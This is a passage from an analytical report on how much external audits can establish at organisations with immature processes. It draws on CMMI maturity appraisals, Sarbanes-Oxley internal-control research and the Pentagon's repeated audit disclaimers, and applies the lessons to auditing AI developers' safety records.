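There is little data on inflated maturity ratings. A year into the reforms, Hayes (2007) wrote in *Appraisal Program Quality Report* that compliance with the reporting rules for levels 4 and 5 "has been an issue". Some appraisers didn't mention the business goals that a company's statistics were supposed to serve, and others submitted a list of measurements with no explanation. The SEI also hadn't decided how much coaching an appraiser could give a company before appraising it.

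Some organisations continued to present forged certificates. The CMMI Institute's *False CMMI Certification* (2018) reported that the Institute "frequently" heard of such cases. Many of the reports came from people checking bids, who would have had nothing to check against before the public list existed. More reports may therefore mean more forgery or better detection, and a count of reports alone can't separate the two.

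Some problems lie with the appraisers. In *Sampled Project and Organizational Support Function Characterizations*, the CMMI Institute complained that many appraisal leaders submitted ratings without the findings behind them, and that some were unwilling to summarise their evidence when asked. The institute's *CMMI Quality* (2025) lists typical faults that its auditors find at levels 4 and 5, such as accepting a simple ratio as a statistical model of how a process performs. Appraisers' consistency at these levels was already a concern in 2001.

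The CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report Performance Results 2026* (2026) covers 24,246 approved appraisals from 2020 to 2025, in which organisations achieved 92% of their business objectives. But the organisations report these results themselves, as the CMMI Institute explained in an earlier edition, so a company that had bought its rating could also report good results.

A much better measure would be the share of randomly audited appraisals that the institute had to overturn, which it could calculate from its own audits. This would give a first estimate of how common bad ratings are. The audit policy provides only for sharing general lessons, without naming the organisations or appraisers involved.

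The rules are better than in 2004, when a buyer often couldn't find out whether an appraisal had taken place. Whether the ratings have become more accurate is unknown.

### The regress problem

A maturity rating is itself the product of an external audit, which limits its value to a safety auditor deciding whether a developer is ready for an audit and whether to rely on its records. The appraisers who gave the rating also depended on the company's documents, its list of projects and what its staff told them. If the company can mislead a safety auditor with these, it could have misled the appraisers too.

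How much inflated ratings matter depends on how common they are, which nobody knows. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have mature processes and all 30 pass an appraisal. If 5% of the other 70 also pass, a developer with a rating has about a 90% chance of being mature. If 20% pass, the chance is about 68%. A rating is least informative when mature developers are rare, because even a low rate of false passes then makes up a large share of the ratings.

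Adding another layer of auditors reduces the problem without removing it. The CMMI Institute checks the appraisers, but then the safety auditor has to trust the institute.

This regress is most damaging to the strong thesis that external audits establish nothing unless the developer is already mature. Appraisers regularly establish that a company is at level 1, and Jane Smith did so after some initial discussions. This would be impossible if audits of immature companies established nothing. Anyone who wants to require a maturity rating before a safety audit must therefore accept that at least one kind of audit works at immature companies.

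Low ratings are also more trustworthy than high ones. They need less evidence, because an appraiser can count a missing record as a weakness, and companies have no reason to bribe an appraiser for a level 1 rating.

An auditor can avoid the regress by testing the specific controls she needs, as accountants do. She could pick ten model releases from public announcements and ask for the approval record and test results behind each one. The company can't leave an awkward release off the list because the releases are already public. To guard against backdating, she could compare the records with copies held by an outside party, such as a cloud provider. If all ten records pass these checks, she has better grounds for relying on the release process than any general rating could give her. The checks don't cover unannounced releases inside the company.

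### CMMI's AI maturity model

These questions now apply to AI as well, because CMMI has a version for it. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors and security specialists that owns the CMMI Institute, announced CMMI AIM (Artificial Intelligence Maturity) in *CMMI AIM will formally launch at Capability Creates Conference, 23-24 June 2026*. The model applies to organisations that build AI and to those that only use it. According to the CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM* (2026), all 31 of CMMI's practice areas now include material on AI, and safety is one of the eight domains the model covers.

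Most of the safeguards should carry over, since the appraisals use CMMI's established methods. Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2025), a lead appraiser's blog, explains that a company's first rating comes from what the institute calls a benchmark appraisal, which needs a team of at least four people and expires after three years. The ordinary system also includes the random sample, the outside lead appraiser and the review before publication. An AI developer that claimed a rating it had never earned would be fairly easy to expose.

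The three-year limit suits AI developers poorly. The leading developers have replaced their models many times since January 2024, but a rating from that month would still be valid in December 2026. Like the "live" certification that Brundage and colleagues propose, a rating for an AI developer should lapse after a major change, such as a new training method or a large increase in the use of internal agents, as well as after a fixed period.

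The appraisers' knowledge is another weak point. The CMMI Institute's *CMMI AIM Lead Appraiser Training* requires experienced CMMI appraisers to have six months' experience of AI adoption and to take a one-day course and an exam. The required knowledge includes basic terms and the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning. That may be enough to check whether managers approved a release before it happened, but not to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was any good. A developer could overwhelm such an appraiser with technical detail, much as O'Connell and Saiedian's contractors did.

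The pilot evaluated IBM Consulting, the outsourcing company Infosys and Government Technical Services Corporation (GTSC), a US contractor. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so the pilot provides little evidence about such developers. IBM Consulting also sponsored the group that wrote the AI material, so it helped set the standard that appraisers then applied to it. ISACA presents the pilot as validating that assessments can be reliable and consistent across industries, but three organisations are too few to establish that. A better test would compare two teams' ratings of the same organisation.

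GTSC's account is still useful, although it comes from a satisfied customer. In ISACA's *How CMMI AI Maturity Shaped GTSC's AI Strategy*, the company says that its staff were using AI almost everywhere but nobody managed it across the organisation. After the evaluation, it appointed a chief AI officer, issued its first company-wide AI security policy and gave each gap an owner. GTSC advises others to "go in looking for gaps, not a good score". Its account fits the view that outside examination can make a company more mature.

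It could safely take that attitude in a pilot, but its benchmark appraisal is planned for 2027, when it will want a rating it can show to customers. ISACA also promotes the model as a way to verify compliance with regulations. If regulators accept it for that purpose, AI developers will have the same reason to chase high ratings as software contractors did in the 1990s.

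## Statistical studies of internal control in company audits

None of the software studies compared outsiders' conclusions about mature and immature companies with what later proved true. Researchers can come close to making that comparison with company accounts because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

Section 302 of the act made managers certify their controls in each quarterly and annual report. Section 404, which took effect for larger listed companies in November 2004, requires managers to report yearly on internal controls over financial reporting and the auditor to give a separate opinion on them. Smaller companies have had to file the managers' report since 2007. The most serious finding is a *material weakness*, a flaw that could let a material misstatement into the accounts. A company with a material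 weakness can still get a clean opinion on its accounts if the auditor does enough substantive testing. Researchers can therefore look up which companies had weak controls, how their auditors responded, and whether the accounts proved accurate.

Many of these weaknesses would count as immature processes in a software company. Accounting Today's *Material weaknesses in internal controls a decade after Sarbanes Oxley* covers 2004 to 2011. Poor documentation and procedures made up 18% of the problems, poorly trained accounting staff 14%, and poor segregation of duties, such as letting one person both approve and record a payment, 11%.

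Weak controls are not randomly assigned to companies, although studies of them are often called natural experiments. In *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007) found that 779 companies with material weaknesses tended to be smaller, younger, financially weaker, more complex and faster-growing than others. Any of these traits could make accounts less reliable even with perfect controls. The studies below adjust only for the traits that researchers can measure.

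### Weak controls and unreliable accounts

Most early studies looked at accruals, the entries that record income or costs before any cash changes hands. A furniture wholesaler that sells $100,000 of sofas on credit in December and expects to collect $95,000 includes that estimate in its accounts for the year. If only $80,000 arrives in the spring, the estimate was poor.

*Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) studied 705 companies that had disclosed at least one material weakness and found that their accruals were generally worse estimates of later cash flows. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation* (Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2006) measured abnormal accruals, the part that a statistical model can't explain from the company's business. Companies with control deficiencies had larger abnormal accruals,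 both positive and negative. Managers trying to impress investors would mostly have inflated profits, so this pattern looks more like carelessness than fraud.

In the sample used in *Evidence on the Audit Risk Model* (Hogan and Wilkins, 2008), abnormal accruals averaged 10.5% of assets at companies with internal control deficiencies, modestly higher than the 8.9% at other companies in the same industries. The medians were closer, at 5.2% and 4.7%, so a minority of companies with very large abnormal accruals probably explains much of the gap in averages.

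The best evidence that controls cause some of this difference comes from companies that repaired them. Skaife and colleagues found that when auditors confirmed a repair, the company's accruals improved relative to those of companies that had not fixed their problems. A company's industry and complexity usually change little from year to year, so they can't easily explain the improvement. But a new finance chief could explain it, by both fixing the controls and making better estimates. Myllymäki (2014), in *The Persistence in the Association between Section 404 Material Weaknesses*, found that misstatements remained more likely at companies with a history of material weaknesses, so auditors should be careful about relying on recently repaired controls.

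Auditors had already examined all of these annual accounts, which suggests that the audits didn't fully make up for the weak controls. But poor accruals aren't necessarily errors. A young company with unpredictable customers may honestly misjudge how many will pay, and no auditor could have made a better estimate.

Doyle and colleagues found that company-wide weaknesses in internal control were associated with low-quality accruals, but weaknesses in a single account were not. An auditor can make up for bad stock records by counting the stock, but if the company's accountants are incompetent, she doesn't know which figures to recheck.

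### What auditors do about weak controls

According to the audit risk model, an auditor should test more when controls are weak. Studies from before 2002 found that auditors adjusted their work to the riskiness of the business, but found little sign that they adjusted it to the quality of its controls.

Hogan and Wilkins revisited the question after the scandals, comparing the audit fees of 284 companies that disclosed control deficiencies under section 302 with 6,451 observations from the same industries. They used fees from the year before the disclosure so the cost of documenting and fixing the controls wouldn't distort the comparison. For an otherwise average company, the predicted fee was $293,746 without a deficiency and $394,538 with one, about a third more. Their estimates imply an increase of about 41% for material weaknesses and 23% for less serious deficiencies.

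A higher fee might pay for more work or compensate the auditor for the risk of a lawsuit. Hogan and Wilkins couldn't separate the two, but *Auditors' Fee Premiums and Low-Quality Internal Controls* did so by using records of auditors' hours as well as their fees. Auditors worked longer when controls were poor, but they also charged a premium, so the increase in fees overstates the extra work.

Weak controls also delay audits. Ettredge, Li and Sun found in 2006 that audits took longer in the first year of section 404. The share of companies that filed their accounts late doubled from 7% in 2003 to 14% in 2004, and about half of the companies with material weaknesses filed late. Delay is a rough measure of audit readiness, since auditors finish sooner if the company can promptly give them what they ask for. Pizzini, Lin and Ziegenfuss (2014), in *The Impact of Internal Audit Function Quality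 and Contribution on Audit Delay*, reason that internal auditors can affect the delay by keeping controls strong and by helping the external auditor. But an audit may also be late because it was careful, so speed alone is weak evidence of the quality of the conclusions.

The evidence so far fits the weak thesis, that immaturity only makes an audit slower and more expensive. But that thesis is true only if the auditors' extra work makes up for the immaturity.

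### Does the extra work succeed?

Lu, Richardson and Salterio (2010), in *Direct and indirect effects of internal control weakness and external audit effort*, tried to measure this with 470 Canadian companies. They used fees as a stand-in for auditors' effort and split the effect of weak controls into two paths. Weak controls harm accruals directly, but they also lead auditors to do more work, which improves accruals. The estimates below are in standard deviations, a common unit that makes the effects comparable:

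- One more unit of control weakness directly increased unexplained accruals by 0.136.
- The same unit of weakness increased audit fees by 0.053.
- One more unit of audit fees reduced unexplained accruals by 0.098.

The auditors' response therefore reduced unexplained accruals by about 0.005 (0.053 × 0.098), which is 4% of the direct harm. Lu and colleagues conclude that auditors can't fully compensate for poorly designed controls.

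Lu and colleagues' figures support the narrower conclusion that auditors did not compensate for weak internal control, but leave open whether they could have. Extra audit effort did help, but it offset little of the harm, mainly because auditors hardly increased their effort. To cancel the harm completely, the increase would have had to be about 26 times as large, assuming that each extra hour helped as much as the one before. Few clients would pay for that, so there may be a practical limit even if there is no theoretical one. The data are also rough, because Canadian companies reported weaknesses in 2006 without an official definition of the term, and the study used one year's audit fees to represent six years of effort.

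Seidel (2014), in *The Effective Use of the Audit Risk Model at the Account Level*, applied a stricter test by checking whether a company with a disclosed weakness in a particular account, such as revenue, later had to restate that account. A restatement is an official correction of published figures, so there is little doubt that the audited figures were wrong. His data cover 22,253 company-years (one company in one year) from 2004 to 2009. Companies later restated the weak account for 9.2% of the 2,606 company-years with such a weakness, compared with a restatement rate of 5.6% for company-years without one.

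Extra effort, which Seidel also measured by unusually high fees, made misstatements less likely in some accounts. The table gives the estimated chance of a misstatement in an account with weak controls when the auditor's effort was two standard deviations below or above the average.

| Account with weak controls | Very low effort | Very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| Value of fixed and intangible assets | 6.0% | 1.0% |
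| Expenses | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Liabilities and reserves | 4.5% | 1.0% |
| Inventory and cost of sales | 2.5% | 0.5% |

With average audit effort, these accounts were still more likely to contain a misstatement than the same accounts at companies with good controls, and only high effort eliminated the difference.

For several other accounts, including leases, derivatives, debt, and a group combining cash, investments and money owed to the company, more effort made no significant difference. Seidel suggests that extra work helps in routine accounts because they contain many similar transactions, so the auditor can take a larger sample. This explanation fits derivatives, which are few and complicated, but not cash or money owed to the company, which auditors can confirm with banks and customers.

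Auditors were more likely to fail when the client was complex, when a small audit firm had a client too big for it, or when the company also had company-wide weaknesses. Timing also mattered, presumably because an auditor who discovers a weakness late has little time to respond. Auditors who worked until close to the filing deadline did better. Mergers and acquisitions were an encouraging exception, as weak controls there were associated with fewer misstatements. Seidel attributes this to auditors paying these rare, prominent transactions enough attention to more than make up for the weak controls.

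These results count against the strong thesis, because if audits of companies with weak controls established nothing, it would be surprising that more than 90% of their accounts were not corrected. But restatements include only errors that somebody found. Companies with bad records may be worse at finding their own mistakes, which would make their audits look better than they were. Regulators may also watch these companies more closely, which would have the opposite effect.

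### Clean reports that were wrong

An auditor can adjust to a weakness only if she knows about it. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) examined companies that later restated their accounts and turned out to have had control weaknesses. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. In the other cases, managers and auditors had declared the controls effective. The share reporting their weaknesses also fell over time, so a decline in reported weaknesses doesn't prove that controls improved.

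Rice and Weber studied only companies that had restated their accounts, and most companies never do, so their finding doesn't mean that two-thirds of all clean control reports are wrong. They warn that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement. The finding is alarming, but it can't be used to estimate how many companies with clean reports and no restatement have weak controls.

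The pattern of failures suggests that incentives were partly to blame. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed to raise money, or paid their auditor a lot for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort or if the auditor or managers were new. *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* compared 56 companies that had to amend their control reports in the first year of section 404 with 344 that reported weaknesses from the start, and found a similar pattern. Large companies, clients of the four biggest audit firms, and companies that paid relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to need an amendment.

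The auditor's skill also matters. *Auditor Attributes and Timely Reporting of SOX 404 Material Control Weaknesses* found that auditors from larger offices, and those with expertise in the client's industry, were more likely to report control weaknesses in time.

Rice and Weber, with Biyu Wu, studied 659 companies that restated their accounts up to 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, only 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged them in hindsight. The companies that had given warning were more likely to face class-action lawsuits, by 5% to 10%, and to lose a top executive, by 15% to 26%. The likely reason is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim they didn't know about it. The researchers adjusted for the size of the misstatement, but the companies that had given warning may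 still have had worse problems in other ways.

Reports on internal control have also missed fraud. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, found that company-wide weaknesses were associated with a higher risk of fraud, but weaknesses in particular processes were not. The American Accounting Association (2017) reported that reports of weaknesses had preceded only 36 of the 127 frauds studied. In three-quarters of those 36 cases, the auditor reported the weakness without noticing that the fraud was already under way.

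Clean control reports, like high maturity ratings, are therefore less believable than bad ones. But researchers can use restatements to count some of the failures in accounting, which outsiders can't do for maturity ratings.

### Do audits improve the controls?

Skaife and colleagues show that companies can repair their controls and get better accounts, but not that audits prompted the repairs. *Sarbanes Oxley Section 404 Work Looking at the Benefits* (2022) surveyed 171 internal auditors, who attributed some control improvements directly to section 404 work. They were in a good position to know, although the law had also made their own jobs more important.

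*Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control* (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016) tested statistically whether control audits improve companies' internal control. It looked at quarterly accounts, which don't get a full audit, so good figures are more likely to reflect good controls than an auditor's corrections. Companies with control audits had better quarterly accounts at first, through 2006. Regulators changed the auditing standard in 2007, and by 2013 the PCAOB judged 15% of the control audits it inspected to be ineffective.

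Some companies don't improve even under repeated examination. Ideagen's *SOX 404 disclosures*, a review of filings from fiscal years 2006 to 2025, reports that 76% of adverse management reports in 2025 came from repeat cases. The overall rate of adverse opinions had fallen for two years, but mostly because newer companies with bad controls had stopped filing. An audit can identify a company's problems, but the company may still lack the money, staff or motivation to fix them.

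Control audits can make the audit of the financial statements worse. China also made control audits mandatory, and Lennox and Wu (2022), in *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, argue that having to publish clients' weaknesses increased conflict between auditors and clients, which made auditors less likely to find and correct misstatements. Similarly, if all of an AI auditor's findings are made public, engineers who would have shown her a broken logging system in private may stop volunteering information.

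Even unaudited disclosures may be informative. The Canadian companies in Lu and colleagues' study described their own weaknesses, and no one audited the disclosures, tested whether the controls worked in practice or certified that the lists were complete. Yet companies that disclosed more weaknesses had less reliable accounts. A regulator could therefore learn something from AI developers' own lists of known gaps before an auditor has checked them, though much less from a developer that listed none.

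### How much of this applies to AI

Like the companies in these studies that had weak controls, AI developers tend to be young, complex and growing very fast, though the leading ones are not small. The distinction between company-wide and local weaknesses probably carries over. An auditor can repeat a single safety test if the developer lost its logs, but if nobody is responsible for keeping logs, the auditor has the same problem as the auditor of the company with incompetent accountants.

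But financial auditors have several kinds of help that AI auditors mostly lack.

| What a financial auditor can use | The nearest equivalent for an AI safety auditor |
|---|---|
| Agreed rules for what counts as a misstatement | The developer's own safety policy, which it can rewrite |
| Double-entry books, in which one missing entry upsets the balance | Compute accounting, if the developer has tracked its computing |
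| Confirmations from banks and customers | Records held by a cloud provider, which show that a model ran but not whether it behaved safely |
| Legal penalties for false accounts | Far fewer penalties, and little experience of enforcing them |
| Restatements, which reveal past errors | Occasional corrections and incidents |

Even with all this help, financial auditors didn't fully make up for weak controls, and most of the companies in Rice and Weber's sample had received clean control reports. It would be surprising if AI auditors did better on claims that depend as heavily on the developer's records, such as whether every internal agent had a monitor. The studies therefore give some support to the middle thesis for such claims, although they show what auditors achieved with ordinary budgets, not the most they could have achieved.

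The comparison understates what direct tests of a model can establish. These tests can include thousands of similar questions, so they resemble the routine accounts for which Seidel found that high effort was effective. Judging whether a developer's whole safety argument is sound is more like auditing derivatives, because there are few separate items to sample and a lot depends on expert judgement.

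Another danger is that an outside test can correct the final result but not the decisions made before it. Feng, Li and McVay (2009) point out that managers base their forecasts, and many of their everyday decisions, on internal reports that no auditor has checked. If the wholesaler's stock records are wrong all year, correcting them in January won't undo the orders it placed in July. Similarly, an evaluator who finds a dangerous ability just before release may prevent the release, but staff may already have spent months giving the model access to the company's own systems because it had passed an internal safety test.

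AI developers could make similar research possible by issuing their own restatements. When a developer finds that a published safety result was wrong, it could publish a dated correction naming the model, the original claim and the cause of the error. Researchers could then check how often outside auditors had approved the claims that were later corrected, and whether they had reported weaknesses in the processes behind them. Rice and Weber's work suggests that a rule requiring these corrections should also protect developers that disclose a weakness early, because otherwise many will wait until somebody else finds it.

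## The Pentagon's audits: auditing before the records were ready

The auditors in those studies worked with ordinary budgets, so the results leave open whether a much larger effort could make up for bad records. The US Defense Department's audits come close to testing this. More than 1,600 auditors worked on its accounts for the fiscal year ending in September 2025, but they had too little evidence to give an opinion. This was the department's eighth disclaimer of opinion in a row, and a ninth followed in November 2026.

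### From the legal duty to the first full audit

The Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 required federal agencies to prepare accounts and submit them to an auditor every year. The first full audit of the Defense Department covered fiscal 2018.

Much of the time in between went on preparation. The department set up an audit-readiness office in 2005, and Congress later made its readiness plan compulsory, with progress reports twice a year. Congress then set a date. DoW OIG's *DoW Financial Statement Audit*, a guide from the department's inspector general, lists a law that required a full audit for fiscal 2018 and accounts that were ready for it by September 2017. (The initials reflect the department's second name since 2025, the Department of War.)

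The full audit went ahead even though earlier, more limited audits had gone poorly. The Army, Navy and Air Force each prepared a simplified schedule of one year's budget activity for fiscal 2015. Three accounting firms audited these schedules, and all three disclaimed an opinion, according to the American Society of Military Comptrollers (ASMC).

### The latest results

Parts of the department can receive clean opinions even when the department as a whole receives a disclaimer. In fiscal 2025, auditors gave separate opinions on 21 unclassified parts of the department. DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026) reports 11 clean opinions, one qualified and nine disclaimers. The parts with disclaimers held 43% of the department's assets and at least 64% of its budgetary resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

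Jules Hurst, the department's chief financial officer, said that 14 of 25 parts had passed their fiscal 2026 audits, up from 11. The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026) reports that these parts hold 56% of the department's assets, the first time that clean opinions have covered a majority. But the majority was partly a forecast, because the coverage figures include opinions not due until January and February 2027, according to the department's announcement in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026).

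One part of the Pentagon that passed its audit for the first time was a fund that pays for retirees' health care. The fund has no tanks or spare parts to count, so its success is a poor guide to whether the Army will pass.

The law now requires a clean opinion on the whole department by December 31, 2028. Days after the department failed its audit for the ninth time, the inspector general ranked a clean audit among the department's most pressing challenges (Sampson, 2026, *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities*).

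### What was missing

The inspector general found 26 material weaknesses in the department-wide accounts for fiscal 2025. The table shows four of the gaps behind the disclaimer.

| Gap | What auditors found | What they couldn't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Missing transaction lists | The department couldn't produce all the transactions behind its totals | Whether a sample represented all of its activity |
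| Unreconciled balances | It couldn't support the opening balance of a Treasury account that more than 50 agencies and programs share | Whether its books match the Treasury's records |
| Unsupported property values | Property systems often lacked controls over items' location, condition and value | Whether the department has $1.3 trillion of physical assets |
| Poorly controlled adjustments | Staff adjusted the books by more than $859 billion in half a year, without controls to ensure that each change was valid and documented | Whether the final figures reflect real transactions |

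The missing lists are the hardest gap to work around, because hiring more auditors doesn't help until someone produces a complete list to sample from.

The F-35 fighter program shows how much auditors can learn without reaching an opinion. The department left the program's government-owned parts and equipment out of its accounts because it couldn't get reliable data about them. DoW OIG concludes that the accounts were materially misstated as a result. The auditors knew the accounts were wrong, but not by how much, because nobody had established the missing property's value.

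The number of financial systems at the Pentagon is uncertain. The inspector general counts 297 major ones in its 2026 report and more than 426 on its website, while Reuters reported "some 149". Different definitions may explain much of the gap, but the inspector general also found that the department had no complete and accurate list of these systems.

### The Marine Corps gets a clean opinion and loses it

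The department chose the Marine Corps as its pilot in 2009 because it was the smallest military service and kept a single general ledger, the master record of its accounts.

| Fiscal year | What the Marine Corps put forward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A claim that its budget statement was ready for audit | The inspector general rejected the claim |
| 2010 | The full budget statement | Disclaimer |
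| 2011 | The full budget statement | Disclaimer, which stood after a three-month extension of the audit |
| 2012 | A schedule covering only that year's appropriations | Clean opinion in December 2013, withdrawn in March 2015 |
| 2023 | Full financial statements | Clean opinion, which it has kept since |

The 2009 claim failed a fairly simple test because, after three months of effort, the Marine Corps had found adequate documents for only 74% of the transactions in a sample.

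Documents from earlier years were the hardest to find, so in June 2012 the department's leaders limited the audit to money Congress had appropriated for fiscal 2012. They planned to add later years until they had a full statement. A speaker in the Congressional Record (2015) complained that officials had changed the accounting firm's contract to accept this "makeshift compilation".

Under the smaller scope, auditors no longer needed to check the old balances, but they faced a new difficulty in establishing that each transaction belonged to the right year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the work in *DOD Financial Management* (2015) and found that the evidence didn't support a clean opinion.

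**Completeness.** About half of the year's budget activity came from other computer systems that fed the Marine Corps ledger, such as those for supplies and shipping. The auditors checked that payroll data had reached the ledger, but not that these other transactions had. Instead, they traced items forward from the ledger, which could not reveal items that had never arrived. Daily reports from 2012 listed thousands of transactions that the ledger had rejected.

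The auditors often accepted weak evidence when the Marine Corps couldn't find an order or a receipt. They relied on data from a defense computer system without checking that the system was reliable. For 72 of 94 shipping payments in one sample, the only support was a combined bill from such a system.

The auditors tested whether Marine Corps staff had recorded transactions in the right year. More than two errors in the sample of 105 would have meant that the controls didn't work, and the auditors found 21. They asked for documents on 334 more payments, but the Marine Corps was too busy answering requests for the next year's audit to provide them. The auditors then accepted extra documents as resolving all 21 errors. GAO could find documents for 18 of the errors, and judged that these documents resolved only six.

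The inspector general had set a limit of $826 million for errors and untested amounts, and counted $773 million. GAO found another $35.8 million that the count had left out, which brought the total to about $809 million, $17 million below the limit. Nobody had tested $3.8 billion of payments that the Marine Corps made in fiscal 2012 but charged to the previous year's appropriations. If 0.5% of that money belonged in the 2012 schedule, the total would have passed the limit.

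The auditors who did the work had noticed many of these problems. According to GAO, their emails show that they didn't think they had the evidence for a clean opinion. Their managers at the inspector general's office told them that the Marine Corps had "earned" one and that they should update the audit documents to support it. The office's statisticians also declined to certify how the auditors had used the sample results. The inspector general disagreed with many of GAO's findings but accepted its recommendations.

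Poor records therefore explain why the audit team couldn't support a clean opinion, but not why the office issued one. A more independent auditor might have published a third disclaimer. This supports the view that a lack of independence can limit an audit more than immature processes do, at least in whether the published conclusion is honest.

The inspector general withdrew the opinion four months before GAO published its report, for a separate reason. The Treasury keeps "suspense accounts" for transactions that nobody can match to a valid appropriation. During the fiscal 2014 audit, the auditors learned that some of these transactions belonged to the Marine Corps. In *Withdrawal of DoD Inspector General Report No. DODIG-2014-028*, Blair (2015) explained that the accounts mixed transactions from every part of the Defense Department, and that neither the Treasury nor the department's accounting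 service had the information to sort them. So the inspector general couldn't tell whether the missing amount was large enough to matter. Blair expected to reissue the opinion after more analysis, but DoD OIG's *Independent Auditor's Report on the United States Marine Corps Schedule* (2013) is still marked as withdrawn.

The Marine Corps got a clean opinion on its full accounts for fiscal 2023, although it still had several material weaknesses. Its auditors relied on substantive testing instead of the Corps's internal controls. The earlier reversal is a reason for some caution about this opinion, but the opinion has held so far.

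### Can enough direct testing replace good records?

The department wants to repeat the Marine Corps' success on a much larger scale. From fiscal 2026, auditors are to visit all significant installations, count the inventory and check its condition. More than 300 auditors from the department's own contract audit agency are also checking warehouses around the world. DoW OIG warns that this approach requires more work from auditors and staff, and may not fix the weaknesses that made it necessary.

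Hurst told Reuters that "passing the audit is ultimately a time problem", and that AI lets auditors test more data. This is the weak thesis, that immaturity makes an audit slower and more expensive but no less conclusive. The Marine Corps' later audit opinions support it, and it is plausible for anything an auditor can count.

It doesn't work for the suspense accounts, because the information needed to sort the transactions didn't exist. The eight disclaimers from fiscal 2018 to 2025 are also strong evidence against the weak thesis as a general rule, because large, compulsory audits failed for lack of records. A defender could reply that the auditors should have spent those years counting instead of testing controls that didn't work. The fiscal 2028 audit will be a fair test of that reply.

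New technology alone won't settle the matter. For fiscal 2026, officials drew samples from a central data platform to avoid the oldest systems, and the Department of War announced that an independent examination had found the platform's financial controls effective. Those controls matter, but they can't show that every transaction reached the platform. The Marine Corps' auditors made the same kind of mistake when they checked the ledger without checking what fed into it.

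### Audit first, or readiness first?

One reading of this history is that auditing an unready organisation buys expensive disclaimers. After the Marine Corps' first failed audit, GAO listed five things that a military organisation must do before it claims to be ready:

- confirm that its lists of transactions are complete
- test its opening balances
- reconcile its key accounts
- answer requests for documents fully and on time
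- verify that its main computer systems are fit for an audit

Audits can also delay repairs. Marine Corps officials told GAO that progress was slow partly because the staff who were supposed to fix the problems were helping the auditors instead. By the end of the fiscal 2012 audit, 130 of the auditors' 177 recommendations were still open. Across the whole Defense Department, 1,911 of the 2,485 findings that auditors issued for fiscal 2025 were repeats, and 622 had come back every year since 2018. The department had no repair date for 929 findings.

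The other reading is that the audits achieved what years of preparation had not. The Navy found $4.3 billion of equipment and supplies that it hadn't been tracking and could now use. It also identified 14 old systems to retire, which should avoid $103 million in costs. Auditors gave managers specific faults to fix, and the number of material weaknesses in the department's separately audited parts fell by 21, to 121, in fiscal 2025.

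Some of these benefits are smaller than they sound. The $4.3 billion is about 0.3% of the department's physical assets. The 5,600 hours that the Army reported saving in a year by automating 79 processes equal roughly three full-time jobs. The department also resolved one of its own material weaknesses by showing that it could leave the accounts for foreign military sales out of its statements, so the improvement came partly from a smaller scope. The Navy could have counted its stock without a full audit, though it apparently hadn't done so in all the years of preparation.

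The case against waiting is that organisations are bad at judging their own readiness, so waiting for a credible claim of readiness could delay an audit for years. The Marine Corps declared itself ready for fiscal 2009 and again for fiscal 2010, and was wrong both times. In July 2011 it reported that it had carried out 88 of 139 recommendations, but GAO found that many of the actions didn't address the underlying weaknesses.

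The two readings partly disagree about what an audit is for. The readiness-first view is right so far if the aim is an opinion on the whole department, since nine full audits have not produced one. But the audits have been useful for finding faults from the start, although repeating a finding for the seventh time adds little.

A small outside check before the full audit would give most of both benefits. In the 2009 review of the Marine Corps, for example, reviewers sampled transactions and correctly warned that a full audit would probably end in a disclaimer. An outsider can test each item on GAO's list in the same way, without relying on the organisation's word or trying to reach an overall opinion.

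Congress's deadline carries a different risk because it requires a clean opinion, not just an audit. That gives officials a reason to narrow the scope or press the auditors, as happened with the Marine Corps. From fiscal 2027, an outside accounting firm will conduct the audit under the inspector general's supervision, which may reduce this risk. But the department is cutting the number of its parts that publish their own accounts, from 22 to seven. Auditors will still examine the other 15 as part of the whole, but the public will no longer see a separate opinion on each.

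### What this shows about a young AI company

The Defense Department's audits are evidence that unready records can limit what an audit establishes, but a single case doesn't show how common this is. The department is also an extreme case, since many other federal bodies usually get clean audit opinions.

The Pentagon's record-keeping problems are worse than an AI developer's because it has $4.7 trillion of assets, some software based on 50-year-old code, and decades of purchases to document. A young company with a few thousand staff and mostly automatic logs could probably put its records in order much faster than the Marine Corps, which took 15 years to get from its first claim of readiness to the fiscal 2023 accounts. The company also has more to lose from a bad report, because its customers and investors can leave, while Congress kept funding the Pentagon after every disclaimer. That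 risk could make the company repair its processes sooner, or try harder to hide their faults.

The AI auditor's job is also harder because a developer may have deleted an early checkpoint or never logged what an internal agent did, whereas an army's tanks are still there when the auditor arrives.

The suspense accounts are probably the most useful comparison, because the problem with them doesn't depend on the department's size or age. Suppose several teams at an AI company run experiments on shared computers under one general account, and nobody records which run belongs to which project. An auditor could verify every experiment on a team's list and still not know how many of the unlabelled runs were that team's. The company could easily prevent this by requiring a label before each run starts, but two years later it might be impossible to reconstruct the labels.

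## AI developers' processes: surveys, disclosures and legal duties

A leading AI developer could probably put its records in order faster than the Pentagon, but outsiders have little direct evidence of whether any developer has done so. Most of their evidence is second-hand. Research groups rate the companies, but the ratings depend on what the companies publish. The companies also describe their own procedures, and a few former employees have complained. Several laws require developers to keep certain records, but that doesn't prove they keep them.

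### Ratings built on public documents

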